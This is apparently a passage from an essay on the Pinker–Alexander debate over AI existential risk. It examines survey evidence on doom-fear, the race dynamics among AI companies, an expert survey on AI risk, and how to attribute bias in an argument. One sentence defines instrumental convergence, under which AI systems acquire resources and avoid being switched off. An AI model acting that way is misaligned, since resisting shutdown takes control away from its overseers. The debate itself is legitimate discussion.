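Pinker's letter appeared under a line calling fear of AI doom possibly counterproductive. He had made a similar argument in 2018. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”* quotes his worry about "the drumbeat of doom" and the survey he used to support it. For that survey, researchers questioned people in four English-speaking countries in 2013. Most of those who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looked grim and so they had to focus on looking after themselves and those they loved.

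This is weak evidence that warnings make people give up. Pessimists may have reached their views for other reasons, and someone who agrees that family comes first may still vote for safety rules. The reaction to Coxon also looks more like a demand for action than apathy. Noahpinion reports that Barack Obama urged Democrats to focus on AI risk, and that Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences.

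Pinker's better evidence that fear can backfire comes from the history of the AI companies. He observes that many of the people driving the race to release AI came from the community that had warned about it. They may have believed that someone careful should develop it first. But fear of reckless competitors can make each company hurry, which increases the danger they are trying to avoid. Pinker would rather concentrate on biological terrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents, and he wants independent oversight, accountability and human control. Alexander wants more safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. Much of what Pinker proposes would be useful even if Alexander is right about the odds.

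Specialists disagree too, and some of them may not know each other's arguments. In 2025 Severin Field published a survey of 111 AI experts, who fell roughly into two groups: those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

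People who already find the danger plausible are more likely to learn its vocabulary, and those who find it silly have little reason to, so sceptics would not necessarily worry more if they did the reading. The sample was also small, and experts who agree to answer questions about AI safety may differ from those who don't. To find out whether learning the arguments makes people worry, researchers would have to teach them to a random half of a group of sceptics and compare the two halves' views some months later. The people in the Forecasting Research Institute's long discussion of AI learned each other's arguments well but hardly changed their views.

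### Explaining a belief without refuting it

Besides objecting to Pinker's arguments, Alexander angrily accused him of spreading claims that people fear AI because they are male, paranoid or live unconventional lives. Pinker denied insulting Alexander personally and said rationalists should distinguish an attack on an idea from an attack on a person. He still called most of the extinction scenarios "preposterous".

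Suppose one of those unflattering explanations is true, and certain people would fear AI whether or not it was dangerous. Their fear would then be no evidence of either danger or safety, just as you can't tell from a smoke alarm that rings all day whether the house is on fire. Judging the danger would require other evidence. Discovering that films make people afraid of AI removes one reason to trust their fear, but it doesn't affect the argument about badly specified goals.

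Sceptics' views can be attributed to bias too. Someone could say that Pinker is calm because he has spent years writing books about progress, or because he has never seen an AI kill large numbers of people. Alexander could be attached to his forecasts because he has published them. All of this might be true, but Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that a person who knows about biases can always find one in an opponent.

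Each man also appeals to the kind of quick judgement in dispute. Alexander wrote that he would like to read Pinker's words aloud to him on a stage and ask "Really? Really?" after every sentence. Pinker used the phrase as the heading for the opening of his November reply, above the scene with the drones. Both want the reader to feel that the other side's view is absurd. In 2019, people might have found the idea of a computer program that could do original mathematics just as absurd, and Pinker changed his mind about language models only after seeing what they could do.
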